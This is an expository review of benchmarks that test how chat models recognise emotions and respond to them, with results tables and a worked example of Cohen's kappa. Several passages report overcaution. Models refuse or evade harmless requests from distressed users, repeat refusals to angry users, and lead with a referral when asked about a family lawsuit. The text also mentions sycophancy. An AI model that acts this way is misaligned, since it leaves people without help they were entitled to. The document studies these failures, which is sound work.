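The offer of an office fails even though it relates to her message. The connection makes it worse, because the offer treats the son's room as spare space. The joke about the hot tub does suggest that she was ready to move on. A reply such as "Hard to beat a hot tub. The quiet must take some getting used to, though" would have acknowledged both parts of her message and let her choose the next subject.

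The final question partly makes up for the model's earlier failure to respond to the quiet house, but it asks her to report on her feelings when she wanted a courier. If the model had already responded to the quiet house, the question would be a clear fail. "I hope he likes having his own duvet there" would have been a gentler way to return to the subject, provided she had said the duvet was for him.

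## Tests that ask models to identify emotions

The criteria in the last four sections apply to a model's replies to users. In many published tests, the model instead reads a short story or dialogue and is asked what someone in it is feeling, and its answer is compared with a fixed key. Such a test could include the message about Biscuit, followed by a question about what the writer feels, with a point given for "sadness".

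Tests that ask models to identify emotions take their format from tests for people. One of these, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (second version, 2002), covers perceiving, understanding, using and managing emotions. It gives people tasks instead of asking them how perceptive they think they are. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* that tasks suit language models too, because a model has no experience of its own to report.

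The first published scores from the early tests for models are out of date, because developers have since replaced the models tested. EQ-Bench (2023) tested how well models identified emotions, judged their strength and interpreted social situations. EmoBench (2024) required models to identify a character's emotion and its cause, and to choose the best way out of an emotional dilemma. EmotionQueen (2024) required them to recognise an important event or an unstated emotion and write an empathetic reply.

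### Sixty dialogues with a hidden emotion

Lv and colleagues gave nine models tasks in Chinese and English. In one task, the speaker describes a feeling fairly openly. In another, with sixty items, the last speaker in a dialogue says one thing and means another.

One of these dialogues is between Mary and her husband, who has secretly deleted his chats with an ex-girlfriend. He tells her the chats were only casual and that he clears his phone's memory out of habit. Mary answers that he and his ex seem to be chatting so happily that perhaps she should keep out of the way. The model must name the emotion behind her remark, and the answer key lists "Dissatisfaction / Anger".

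The model chooses from 62 labels and gets credit only for an exact match. Annoyance, irritability and resentment are also on the list, but a model that chose one of them for Mary would get no credit.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column ranks the models on a separate task, in which they wrote replies to upset users.

| Model | Open emotion, English | Hidden emotion, Chinese | Hidden emotion, English | Rank for replies, English |
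|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7 | 57.2 | 38.3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.2 | 48.2 | 33.3 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 60.3 | 57.6 | 31.9 | 8 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 30.8 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 52.8 | 49.8 | 30.6 | 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.9 | 51.1 | 25.8 | 2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 47.5 | 35.6 | 24.7 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 43.3 | 39.2 | 24.2 | 9 |
| Kimi K2 | 47.5 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 1 |

Every model did worse on hidden emotions than on open ones, in both languages. Even so, all nine did much better than random guessing, which would rarely pick the right label out of 62.

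Lv and colleagues conclude from the models' mistakes that they tend to confuse restrained resistance with passive hurt. In one dialogue, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" and offers nothing better, and the junior asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models labelled this as grievance, but the answer key lists aversion or dissatisfaction.

The low English scores are harder to interpret. Lv and colleagues connect them with cultural differences in how openly people express feelings. But they chose the labels partly for their relevance to Chinese, and some of the English is stiff. Mary's last line ends "do you want me to avoid it?", which few English speakers would say to a husband. The researchers translated the items back to check that the meaning had survived, but a line can keep its meaning and still sound unnatural.

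All nine models date from 2025, and their developers have released newer ones since, so the scores may not hold for the models people use now.

### What people say and what they imply

In *Surfacing the Unsaid*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models on CUE-Bench, a collection of 51,823 Chinese passages from conversations, social media, customer service and other sources. Each passage has one label for the feeling its words express and another for the feeling it implies in context. Each label can be positive, neutral or negative, so there are nine possible combinations.

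For example, "It was nothing special, just first place in the provincial contest" is neutral on the surface but positive underneath. "Fine, keep following this plan. I won't comment on the result" is neutral on the surface but negative underneath. An announcement that a meeting has moved to three o'clock is neutral in both respects.

The neutral passages are useful because a tester can use them to work out a false-alarm rate, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

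Zheng and colleagues asked six models to identify the combination and choose one of 25 emotions. They first asked directly, then guided the models by telling them to work out what the words expressed and what the context implied before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Combination, asked directly | Combination, guided | Emotion, asked directly | Emotion, guided |
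|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 42.4 | 54.9 | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.8 | 51.2 | 23.7 | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.2 | 51.0 | 24.7 | 31.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.7 | 45.8 | 11.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.0 | 42.4 | 20.9 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3 | 36.2 | 14.2 | 19.0 |

GLM-5.1, a later version of a model in the previous table, still named the emotion correctly only about a third of the time. The two tests differ too much for anyone to measure progress by comparing them.

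Models also supplied most of the answers. DeepSeek V4 Flash and another model labelled 60,000 passages, and the researchers kept the label for the 20,000 on which they agreed. People checked 10,000 of the rest. For the others, a language model chose between the two labels, and the researchers dropped any passage where its choice changed with the order of the options. In total, models decided about 41,800 of the final labels, and one of those models was also tested.

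Expert checks on samples of this work were mostly reassuring, but less so for passages that express something negative in neutral words. An audit covered 1,500 passages on which the first two models had disagreed. On the neutrally worded negative passages, the model choosing between the labels was inconsistent or disagreed with human reviewers 62 per cent of the time. Many users mention their troubles in neutral words, so the answer key is weakest on the kind of passage that matters most to someone testing chat models.

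### Whose answer is the right one

People disagree about emotion labels as well. When three experts independently relabelled 300 of Zheng and colleagues' passages, their agreement on the emotion was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed more about the nine combinations, at 0.52. With 25 emotions to choose from, a model can disagree with the key and still give an answer that some experts would choose.

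An alternative is to let the person who felt the emotion decide what it was. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people named their own emotions. They hid the emotion words and asked 14 models to fill them in. In one post, the hidden word was "afraid". The writer had won a film role, but the director didn't know that they had no acting experience.

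GPT-4o, the strongest of the larger models, found the author's exact word 31 per cent of the time, or 36 per cent after seeing four similar posts. RoBERTa, a far smaller model trained to fill in missing words, matched the 31 per cent score. This suggests that the test partly measures skill at guessing words.

Exact matching also gives no credit for near misses. Models often wrote "angry" where the author had written "furious", or "afraid" for "terrified". So Shu and colleagues also compared the basic emotions that people associate with each word, which gives credit for "angry" in place of "furious". By this measure, GPT-4o's first score rose to 39 per cent.

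They then took 213 posts where GPT-4o and the author still differed, and asked three emotion experts which word fitted better, without telling them where each word came from. By majority vote, the experts chose the model's word 97 times and the author's 89 times. They accepted both in five cases and reached no majority in the other 22. They were unanimous on only 36 per cent of the posts.

When the experts overruled authors about their own feelings, they were judging which word suited the story, and the post may have left out the author's reasons for choosing a word. The author's word is probably the better guide to what the author felt, but the model's may be just as reasonable a reading of the post. An exact-match key would mark as wrong all 97 words that the experts preferred.

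### Messages written around an emotion

Many tests use messages written by a language model, because this is quick and the model can also supply the answers. *WavBench* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) did this for part of a test of models that people talk to aloud. The writing model receives a scenario and an emotion, and has to write a vivid user message that reflects the scenario and implies the emotion without using words such as "happy" or "sad". It also writes a suitable reply and adds the emotion as the label.

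A writer following these instructions for a dog's death and the emotion "sad" might produce, "His lead's still on the hook, and this morning I filled his bowl again." Every detail suggests sadness because the message was written to convey it. Biscuit's owner, however, mentions the death to explain a cancellation, and most of the message is about an order of dog food. A model could do well on messages written to convey an emotion and still miss the emotion in a message like the owner's.

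"Neutral" is one of the test's seven emotion labels, so not every message has to convey a strong feeling. But for a neutral message, the same instructions would ask the writer to imply the emotion "neutral", which is poorly suited to getting ordinary remarks. It is unlikely to produce, for example, a message from someone who mentions being widowed in 2009 because they have to put it on a form. Neutral messages need as much care as emotional ones, and a later section explains how to write them.

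Li and colleagues turned the messages into speech and discarded any recording for which a classifier scored the intended emotion below 0.5. This is a sensible way to catch synthetic voices that sound wrong, but it also removes recordings in which the speaker sounds only slightly upset.

There is some evidence on how far results from planted cues carry over to real conversation. In *EmoS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write conversations for synthetic voices. In one, the user speaks slowly and sobs while saying, in neutral words, that they have looked at the feedback from yesterday's job interview. The models being tested heard a reply and graded its emotional intelligence from 1 to 4, rather than naming the emotion.

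The researchers then repeated the test with 531 examples from YouTube conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 54 to 43 per cent and GPT-4o Audio's from 53 to 36. The accuracy of a model that the researchers had trained on their own synthetic conversations fell from 84 to 63 per cent. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy hardly changed, but it had scored only 37 per cent on the first test.

Real recordings contain background noise and hesitation, so planted cues may not explain the whole drop. Still, a tester with only the synthetic results would have overestimated most of these models.

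### From the right label to a fitting reply

People who choose a chat model using these tests assume that a model that identifies feelings well will also reply well. Lv and colleagues' rankings barely support this. In English, Kimi K2 ranked last at identifying hidden emotions but first for its replies, while in Chinese GPT-5 ranked first at identifying them and last for its replies.

One of the messages came from a woman who had cooked a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary. Her husband arrived late with no present, although he had recently remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife and reminded the colleague about it. Doubao's reply pointed out this contrast. GPT-5 briefly said that her feelings were valid, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options.

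GPT-5 seems to have struggled mainly with its manner. In English, it came second for helping users cope with their feelings, but last for matching their tone and for sounding natural.

The rankings also have weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the replies and was also one of the nine models ranked. It was instructed to penalise long replies and stiff, formulaic ones, so a model that tended to write lists would have ranked low however well it understood the user. The models also replied to different messages from the ones they had labelled, so the study can't show a model naming a feeling correctly and then mishandling the same message. AttuneBench, which the next section covers, offers further evidence that how well a model recognises emotions doesn't always match how well it replies.

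A simpler reason to doubt the assumption is that an emotion label leaves out much of what a reply depends on. "Sadness" could be the right label for both "Mum died this morning" and "My aunt's died, so I can't make the dentist on Friday", but only the second message calls for an email to the dentist. The label also doesn't show whether the user has asked for something, how long ago the death was, or whether the model has already offered sympathy.

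Sometimes, though, the exact emotion matters. Suppose the junior colleague pastes the exchange about the "immature" proposal into a chat and asks for help with a follow-up email. A model that takes the question about suggestions as a sign of hurt might draft a conciliatory email when the user was pushing back and wants a firmer one.

### Noticing without being asked

For the dialogue about the deleted chats, the question in the test is which emotion is "hidden behind" Mary's final statement. This wording reveals that Mary feels an emotion she isn't openly expressing. The 62 possible answers include calmness and boredom, but none means "nothing in particular". Biscuit's owner, by contrast, asks only how to cancel an order, so the model has to recognise the emotional stakes without being told to look for them.

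In Zheng and colleagues' results, guidance raised GLM-5.1's score on the nine combinations by more than twelve points, but DeepSeek V4 Flash's by less than two. Even without guidance, the models were asked to look for feelings, and leaving out that request could make a larger difference than leaving out the guidance did.

Li and colleagues come closer to measuring that gap. In one part of their test, the user asks outright whether the model can tell how they feel. Qwen3-Omni identified the emotion 93 per cent of the time, GPT-4o Audio 86 per cent, Kimi-Audio and MiMo-Audio 77 per cent, and Step-Audio 2 mini 75 per cent. In another part, the user just talks, and a judge scores the content and the voice of the reply out of ten. In single exchanges, none of the five models averaged more than 2.5 for content or 3.5 for voice.

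The two parts measure different things, which makes the apparent steep fall hard to interpret. The second covers accents, background sounds and other features as well as emotion. The content scores are also suspiciously low. The judge's instructions reserve a score of two for ungrammatical and unclear replies, and GPT-4o Audio's average reply is unlikely to be that poor. The results are consistent with a gap between prompted and unprompted recognition, but they can't show how big it is.

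A tester can measure the gap better by using the same messages for both tasks. The model first answers the message about Biscuit as it would answer any user. The tester then shows it the message again in a separate chat, so that neither answer influences the other, and asks what, if anything, the message reveals about the writer's circumstances. Including "if anything" allows the model to say that the message reveals nothing.

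### Using a label test to explain a bad reply

When a test has a fixed answer key, a computer can mark sixty answers in moments, and nobody has to judge whether a reply was tactful. A tester can repeat the test whenever a developer updates a model, though it is worth running each item several times because a model's answers can vary. The test can also reveal a consistent mistake, such as taking resistance for hurt, that would not show up in a general empathy score.

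These tests may be most useful for explaining why a reply went wrong. If a user mentions a death in a cancellation request and the model sends only the cancellation steps, asking it about the same message in a separate chat helps to show whether it missed the death or recognised it and left it out.

| When the tester asks | In the ordinary reply | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model mentions the dog's death | It acknowledges the death | It recognises the loss and responds to it |
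| The model mentions the dog's death | It gives only the steps | It can recognise the loss, but doesn't do so unprompted or doesn't use it |
| The model finds nothing | It gives only the steps | It may not have understood the message |
| The model finds nothing | It offers condolences | It may offer them to everyone, or the tester's question may be unclear |

A developer would respond differently to each. A model that doesn't know what "put down" means needs a better understanding of language, and more training in sympathetic phrasing won't help. A model that recognises the death only when asked may need different training examples or, if a shop had told it to discuss only orders, just a different instruction.

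## Tests that examine models' replies

To find bad replies, a tester lets the model answer as it would answer any user and scores what it wrote. The tester can then use a label test to explain a bad reply. Researchers have scored replies to single written messages, to simulated users and in real conversations, each closer to ordinary use than the last.

Even a realistic test will miss misplaced sympathy unless it includes messages that call for none. Reani and Tian's (2026) *LCAM*, a framework for diagnosing faults in conversational AI, distinguishes "underfit", where a system does too little for the user, from "overreach", where it does too much. Ignoring Biscuit's death is underfit, while offering condolences to someone who has merely found cheaper dog food is overreach. Reani and Tian think their framework may be less necessary for purely transactional exchanges, but that exception seems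 too broad, since Biscuit's owner is in such an exchange.

### Single written messages

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) uses a method very close to matched pairs. The researchers took existing test questions and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each, leaving the question itself unchanged. They gave the questions with and without the added sentence to two small models and to fine-tuned versions of each, including one trained for warmth, and compared the accuracy and style of the answers.

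A tester could reuse these pairs to count how often a model acknowledges the added sentence, and use the plain questions to measure its false-alarm rate. The weakness is that the added sentence is unrelated to the question. In "I've had a horrible day. What's the capital of Mongolia?", a model can ignore the first remark without misunderstanding the second. In the message about Biscuit, by contrast, the death is the reason for the cancellation.

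A model's reply can depend a good deal on where in the message the user expresses a feeling. *EmoRSS* (2026) presents a method for stopping models from refusing harmless requests because the user is upset. In the main test, the distress comes in a separate opening before the request. As a check, the researchers had a model rewrite the messages so that the distress was part of the request, and gave 124 harmless ones to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Llama acknowledged the distress without dealing with the request 34 times, and Qwen3 did so 36 times. With the distress in a separate opening, the counts were 5 and 10.

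These replies have uptake, but they fail the user because they don't provide help. Outright refusals were rarer for the rewritten messages, so a tester who counted only refusals would have thought the models were performing better. The method reduced refusals but hardly changed the number of evasive replies from Llama, which went from 34 to 33.

Both models are small, though, and the messages were very emotional. The model that checked them rated the distress in the harmless messages at 4.35 out of 5 on average, and "We had to put Biscuit down on Tuesday" would presumably score lower. The figures are a good reason to vary where the loss appears in a test message, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a leading model would fail to give Biscuit's owner the steps.

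### Simulated users

The simplest way to test a model over several replies is to choose all the user's messages in advance. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) starts with Reddit posts by people seeking support. A language model divides each post into fragments in chronological order, and the researchers send these one at a time to the model being tested. Another model then labels the kinds of support in the replies, such as sympathy.

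Every model receives the same messages, which makes comparison easy, but the user can't react to the replies. If a model asks "Did your sister at least apologise?", nobody reads the question, and the next message may be about the rent, as if the user had changed the subject.

*EIBench* (2026) uses simulated users who react to the model's replies. The simulator tracks each user's emotional state and their relationship with the model, and a model scores well by improving both. Current models were better at offering support and building rapport than at keeping a boundary when the user pushed back. This weakness matters for small troubles too, because the quickest way to cheer up a grounded teenager may be to agree that their parents are being unfair.

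But whether the person feels better is an odd standard for some replies. "I'm so sorry about your mum" can be exactly the right thing to say even if the person feels no better afterwards.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models under pressure in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*. They took 298 dialogues from ProsocialDialog, a collection of conversations about ethically sensitive situations, ranging from serious crimes to harmless chat. From each dialogue, a language model wrote a profile of the user's background, emotional vocabulary, habits, attitude to the assistant, sense of responsibility and apparent goal. A model then played that user, following a five-stage plan in which the user hesitantly raises a difficult situation, begins to judge others and distance themselves from the situation, grows angry, challenges the assistant, and finally restates their position wearily.

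The researchers ran every scenario on five models, with and without the plan, which made 2,980 dialogues. They sorted the failures into three categories.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affective misalignment | The model repeats a refusal, misses rising anger or offers stock sympathy | It says it is sorry the user is struggling, then immediately says that stealing is never okay |
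| Ethical guidance failure | The model contradicts itself, accepts excuses, avoids the question of responsibility or moralises vaguely | It says the matter isn't a huge deal, then tells the user to take full responsibility |
| Cross-dimensional failure | Sympathy weakens the guidance, or the guidance ignores the user's feelings | A user says that pills made them lose control, and it replies that illegal behaviour can never be justified |

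The first category is the most relevant to everyday conversation. A tester who only searched replies for "I'm sorry" would pass the reply about stealing, even though the sympathy doesn't affect the rest of the reply.

GPT-4o had at least one breakdown in 64 per cent of dialogues without the plan and 77 per cent with it. In the scenarios that the researchers labelled benign, the rate across all five models rose from 84 to 93 per cent. These rates don't represent ordinary chat, because the researchers designed the simulated users to be adversarial. The plan has them raise a moral problem and confront the assistant even when the original conversation was harmless, so the benign scenarios can't stand in for messages that call for no sympathy. All five models are also well behind current ones.

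Deng and colleagues briefly connect their findings with conversation analysis. They suggest that models that keep repeating a refusal have failed at repair, the field's term for how people deal with problems of speaking, hearing and understanding as they arise. This description fits a model that gives an increasingly angry user the same refusal word for word. But the categories came from comparing dialogues, especially low-scoring ones, rather than from examining how each speaker interpreted the previous turn.

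That kind of analysis would be hard to apply here anyway, because the simulated user's next turn doesn't show how the user reacted to the reply. The user gets angrier because the plan calls for it, and might well have done so even after an excellent reply. The study can show that models respond badly to an escalating user, but not that their replies caused the escalation.

### Two hundred real conversations

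For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected 200 conversations between 11 American adults and a range of chat models. Each conversation had a topic randomly assigned from a list of fifty, which included debt, breakups, pets, sleep and cooking. Conversations had to last at least five exchanges, and most ended after five or six.

The participants then went through their conversations turn by turn. They tagged changes in their mood and answered at least ten yes-or-no questions about each reply, once for what the model had done and once for what they would have preferred. The model used these preferences to write a second reply. The participants also wrote their own ideal reply and compared all three replies.

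Several of the questions match the criteria of uptake, order and topic shift quite closely. They cover whether the reply acknowledged the message's emotional content, gave advice before asking any clarifying questions, or introduced a new topic. The record of preferences is just as valuable. Someone chatting about cooking could say they had wanted no acknowledgement, and a tester could use such answers to calculate a false-alarm rate, although Lubrano and colleagues don't report one.

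They tested 11 newer models on these conversations. At each turn, a model drafted its own reply, which an LLM judge scored. The model then predicted the participant's mood tags, yes-or-no answers and ranking of the three replies. The table ranks the models from 1 (best) to 11. For the yes-or-no questions, it uses the participants' preferred answers.

| Model | Mood tags | Yes-or-no preferences | Preferred reply | Own drafts, as judged |
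|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral Large | 11 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| MiMo v2 Pro | 5 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7 | 4 | 11 | 11 |

Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which reply a participant would prefer and the worst at predicting their answers to the yes-or-no questions. Mistral Large was the best at predicting those answers and the worst at mood tags. Lubrano and colleagues conclude that the four abilities are largely independent.

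Predicting which reply participants preferred was hard. Opus 4.7 was right in about 65 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. Five of the models tended to rank the replies in the opposite order from the participants. Of three people who tried the same task on seven conversations, the best reached 72 per cent and the worst did no better than guessing.

### What a single empathy score hides

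Lubrano and colleagues also combined the results into one score out of 100. All 11 models scored between 50.1 and 54.3, so a customer who saw only that score might conclude that the choice hardly matters. The ranking also depends on the weights. Opus 4.7 would rank first if only preferred replies counted and last if only yes-or-no preferences did.

The combined score also leaves out the drafts. Lubrano and colleagues treat the draft scores as supplementary because they come from a single judge, Mistral Large, which was also one of the models tested. That is a sensible precaution, but a company could choose the model with the highest combined score on this "emotional intelligence" test without any evidence of how well it writes.

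The rankings probably look independent both because the abilities are separate and because some of the measurements are imprecise. Scores for mood tags ran only from 0.227 to 0.278, and a stricter version of the measure didn't reliably separate the models, so the difference between third and eighth place may mean very little. The models differed much more in how well they predicted preferred replies. Three participants supplied 128 of the 200 conversations, but one of the two Opus models was best at this task for seven of the 11 participants, so the result doesn't depend on a single participant.

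Testers should therefore check what an "empathy score" measures. A score for naming moods is weak evidence of whether the model will acknowledge Biscuit, and a score for predicting preferences may be weak evidence of either ability.

AttuneBench also doesn't test how a newer model's reply would affect later turns. The newer models see the whole conversation so far, but participants never see their drafts. If a draft brings up resit dates too early, the participant's next message still responds to a different model, which was GPT-4o mini in 119 of the conversations. The yes-or-no answers also describe that older model's replies. A tester could learn more from the same conversations by having people answer the questions about the new drafts.

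### What made people feel misunderstood

*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) studied people using a chat model for their own purposes. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company held 695 conversations. About 44 per cent were information tasks, such as help with writing, and the rest concerned personal or work issues. After each conversation, participants rated the empathy of every reply from "very poor" to "very good", or marked it as not applicable.

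Participants in SENSE-7 considered empathy applicable to only 46 per cent of the 6,997 turns. This makes it unusually good evidence about ordinary use, where many messages call for no sympathy. But it doesn't give a clear false-alarm rate, because a participant who received unnecessary condolences could reasonably have marked them either as poor or as not applicable.

Conversations with at least one reply rated poor had an overall empathy score about 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale, after allowing for the model, the topic and the participant's characteristics. One bad reply may well spoil a conversation, but participants rated the replies afterwards, and someone who was already fed up might have marked individual replies more harshly.

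The participants' comments are more informative about what went wrong. One participant, who was having trouble with their boss, complained that the model was "jumping to solutions right away" and kept pushing the same solution when the participant returned to their feelings. Another, who was anxious, found it really helpful that the model acknowledged their anxiety before giving advice. Both comments support the criterion of order, and this time the evidence comes from people who were talking to a machine.

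A third participant was worried about making progress on several projects and received seven suggestions from the model. They replied that this was "kind of overwhelming". The model apologised and sent three more. The participant called the empathy superficial and said they would have felt invalidated if a person had done this. The apology acknowledged the complaint to some extent, but the model repeated its mistake by adding more suggestions.

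Refusals could also hurt. When a participant described their guilt and heartbreak over suing their sister, the model said it couldn't help and suggested a mental health professional or someone they trusted. The participant understood the recommendation but objected to the model leading with it.

One problem Suh and colleagues identify is a model's failure to use what the participant has already said. Someone who asked for a short introduction to an email got five paragraphs, complained, and got five more. They gave up, saying it was a waste of their time if the model couldn't recognise its own errors. By contrast, a dog owner felt heard when the model remembered that they had been taking shorter walks. A tester who looked only for sympathetic phrases would miss both the failure and the success.

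The participants had first read definitions of seven aspects of empathy, which may have influenced what they noticed. One said the definitions had changed their idea of empathy from remarks like "wow that sounds really hard" to something more subtle. The models were also old, based on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the complaints are better evidence of what bothers people than of how often current models behave that way.

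*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026), which draws partly on these conversations, points out that a model can score well on empathy by using one effective pattern in every turn. "That sounds really hard" may be a good reply to the first message but irritating by the fifth. The researchers therefore measure repetition separately from empathy, which is sensible in any test with more than one turn.

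Developers have much larger collections of real conversations. Anthropic found that people's messages became more positive over the course of supportive conversations with Claude. This is reassuring but weak evidence that the replies were good, because people who announce a death often turn to something positive before they leave the subject, and many people end a conversation by saying thank you.

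The following table compares what a tester could learn about everyday talk from each of the main tests.

| Test | Messages that call for no sympathy? | Do later turns count? | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* | Yes, the plain questions | No | Uptake and order, if someone scores the replies for them |
| *EmoRSS*, rewritten messages | No | No | Uptake, and sympathy that replaces help |
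| *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* | No, the posts all seek support | Yes, but the user can't react | Uptake |
| *EIBench* | Not as a separate check | Yes | None directly, only changes in the simulated user |
| Deng and colleagues | In name only | Yes | Some failures of uptake |
| Lubrano and colleagues | Yes, through participants' preferences | Yes, but the tested model doesn't affect them | Uptake, topic shift and part of order, in the original replies |
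| Suh and colleagues | Yes, about half the turns | Yes | All three, but mainly through comments |

### Where crisis tests stop being evidence

Developers' reports on model safety, called system cards, often include tests of emotional conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests based on difficult examples from real use, including conversations about self-harm and, for users under 18, emotional reliance on the model. In some of the self-harm tests, the model can recognise the danger only by connecting several messages. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety evaluations, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use.

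The main measure is whether a reply breaks OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI used a similar measure in its 2025 tests on mental health and emotional reliance, with language models as graders. A reply that gave Biscuit's owner the cancellation steps and then recommended a puppy formula would pass. These scores therefore can't detect poor uptake, the wrong order or a clumsy change of subject.

Anthropic's published tests have much the same focus. *Protecting well being of users* concentrates on suicide and self-harm, and on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that new instructions for the model on claude.ai had largely fixed this and some other problems. It reported that the later Mythos 5.1 had mixed results overall but refused few harmless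 requests on sensitive topics.

Both companies check for unnecessary refusals, so their tests include messages that need only ordinary help. These checks are their closest measure of false alarms. But a model that answers the question and adds three paragraphs of unwanted concern doesn't count as refusing.

Crises are also a small part of what people bring to a chat model. According to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users express suicidal intent in a given week and that 0.07 per cent show signs of psychosis or mania. That is still many people, and they need their own tests. But the estimates don't cover someone whose dog has died or who has failed a fourth driving test.

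Some crisis tests resemble tests of everyday conversation. In some of the messages that Moore and colleagues (2025) used, the user mentions a loss and then asks a factual question. The question sounds harmless, but after the loss it suggests that the user may be in danger. A good reply recognises the risk and doesn't simply supply the fact. Deng and colleagues cite this work as evidence that advanced models still respond inappropriately in mental health contexts.

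The message about Biscuit has the same form, a loss followed by a practical question, but a good reply to it answers the question. A model could get a perfect score on the crisis test by treating every loss mentioned before a question as a warning sign. That model would then give a helpline number to someone who wanted to stop a dog food delivery. The crisis test is evidence that a model can connect a loss with the question beside it, but it doesn't show whether the model replies well when the user is in no apparent danger and has asked for something harmless.

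## Choosing who scores the replies

Suppose a model answers Biscuit's owner, "So sorry about Biscuit. Go to Orders, choose the repeat order and press Cancel." The owner could say how this felt to read. A tester could also ask a communication expert, a few crowdworkers (people paid to do short tasks online) or an LLM judge to score it, but the owner and these scorers don't all have the same information.

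| Scorer | What they have to go on | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Their own circumstances, what they wanted and how the reply felt | Patterns in the replies that other people get |
| Trained expert | The text, the criteria and practice in applying them | How the reply felt to the person who received it |
| Crowdworker | The text and an ordinary reader's reaction | Fine distinctions in the criteria |
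| LLM judge | The text and the tester's instructions | Anything about the user that isn't in the text, and sometimes the difference between a warm reply and a fitting one |

Only the user knows whether they wanted sympathy, so it makes sense to have users rate replies from their own conversations, as Lubrano and colleagues and Suh and colleagues did. But a tester who writes the messages has no user to ask and has to rely on other readers.

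### Measuring agreement with kappa

Before relying on any of these readers, a tester needs to know whether two of them would give the same answer. For example, two coders might read the same 100 replies to messages that mention a loss and decide whether each reply acknowledges the loss.

| | Second coder says yes | Second coder says no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder says yes | 60 | 10 |
| First coder says no | 10 | 20 |

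The two scorers agree on 80 of the 100 replies, so their agreement is 0.80. But each says yes 70 per cent of the time. Two people answering at random at that rate would both say yes in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of cases and both say no in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so chance agreement is 0.58.

Cohen's kappa measures how much the coders agree beyond chance, with 0 meaning no more than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Here observed agreement is 0.80 and chance agreement is 0.58, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. For ratings on a scale, weighted kappa counts a disagreement between 1 and 5 as much worse than one between 4 and 5.

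Kappa is less stable when the behaviour is rare, as unwanted condolences should be. Suppose two coders read 100 replies. Both find unwanted condolences in 2 and neither finds any in 90. They disagree on the other 8, with each coder finding condolences in a different 4. They agree on 92 per cent of the replies, but kappa is only about 0.29. If they had agreed that two of the disputed replies contained condolences, one from each coder's 4, kappa would have been about 0.54. A tester who reports kappa for false alarms should therefore report the counts as well.

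### What experts can agree on

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared experts, crowdworkers and models as scorers of 200 text conversations. In each, one person shares a trouble and another tries to help. The researchers took 50 conversations from each of four collections, and each collection had its own framework, a set of questions about the helper's replies:

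- Empathetic Dialogues has three questions, on whether the replies show understanding, are relevant and are easy to read.
- EPITOME has three, on whether they express warmth, explore the person's experience and communicate an understanding of it.
- Perceived Empathy has nine, mostly on whether the person would feel, for example, understood or cared for.
- Lend an Ear, the researchers' own framework, has six, on three helpful behaviours and three unhelpful ones, such as giving unsolicited advice.

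Three of the paper's authors served as experts and answered every question, which produced 3,150 ratings. One had trained with another, which may have brought their judgements closer together. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded, produced another 3,150 ratings, and crowdworkers supplied 2,844.

The table shows weighted kappa for nine of the 21 questions. The first column of figures is the median kappa for the three pairs of experts. The other columns compare Gemini's and the crowdworkers' ratings with the experts' median rating.

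| Does the helper... | Experts with each other | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give practical advice or support? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explore the person's experience? | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Shift the focus to themselves? | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Give unsolicited advice? | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
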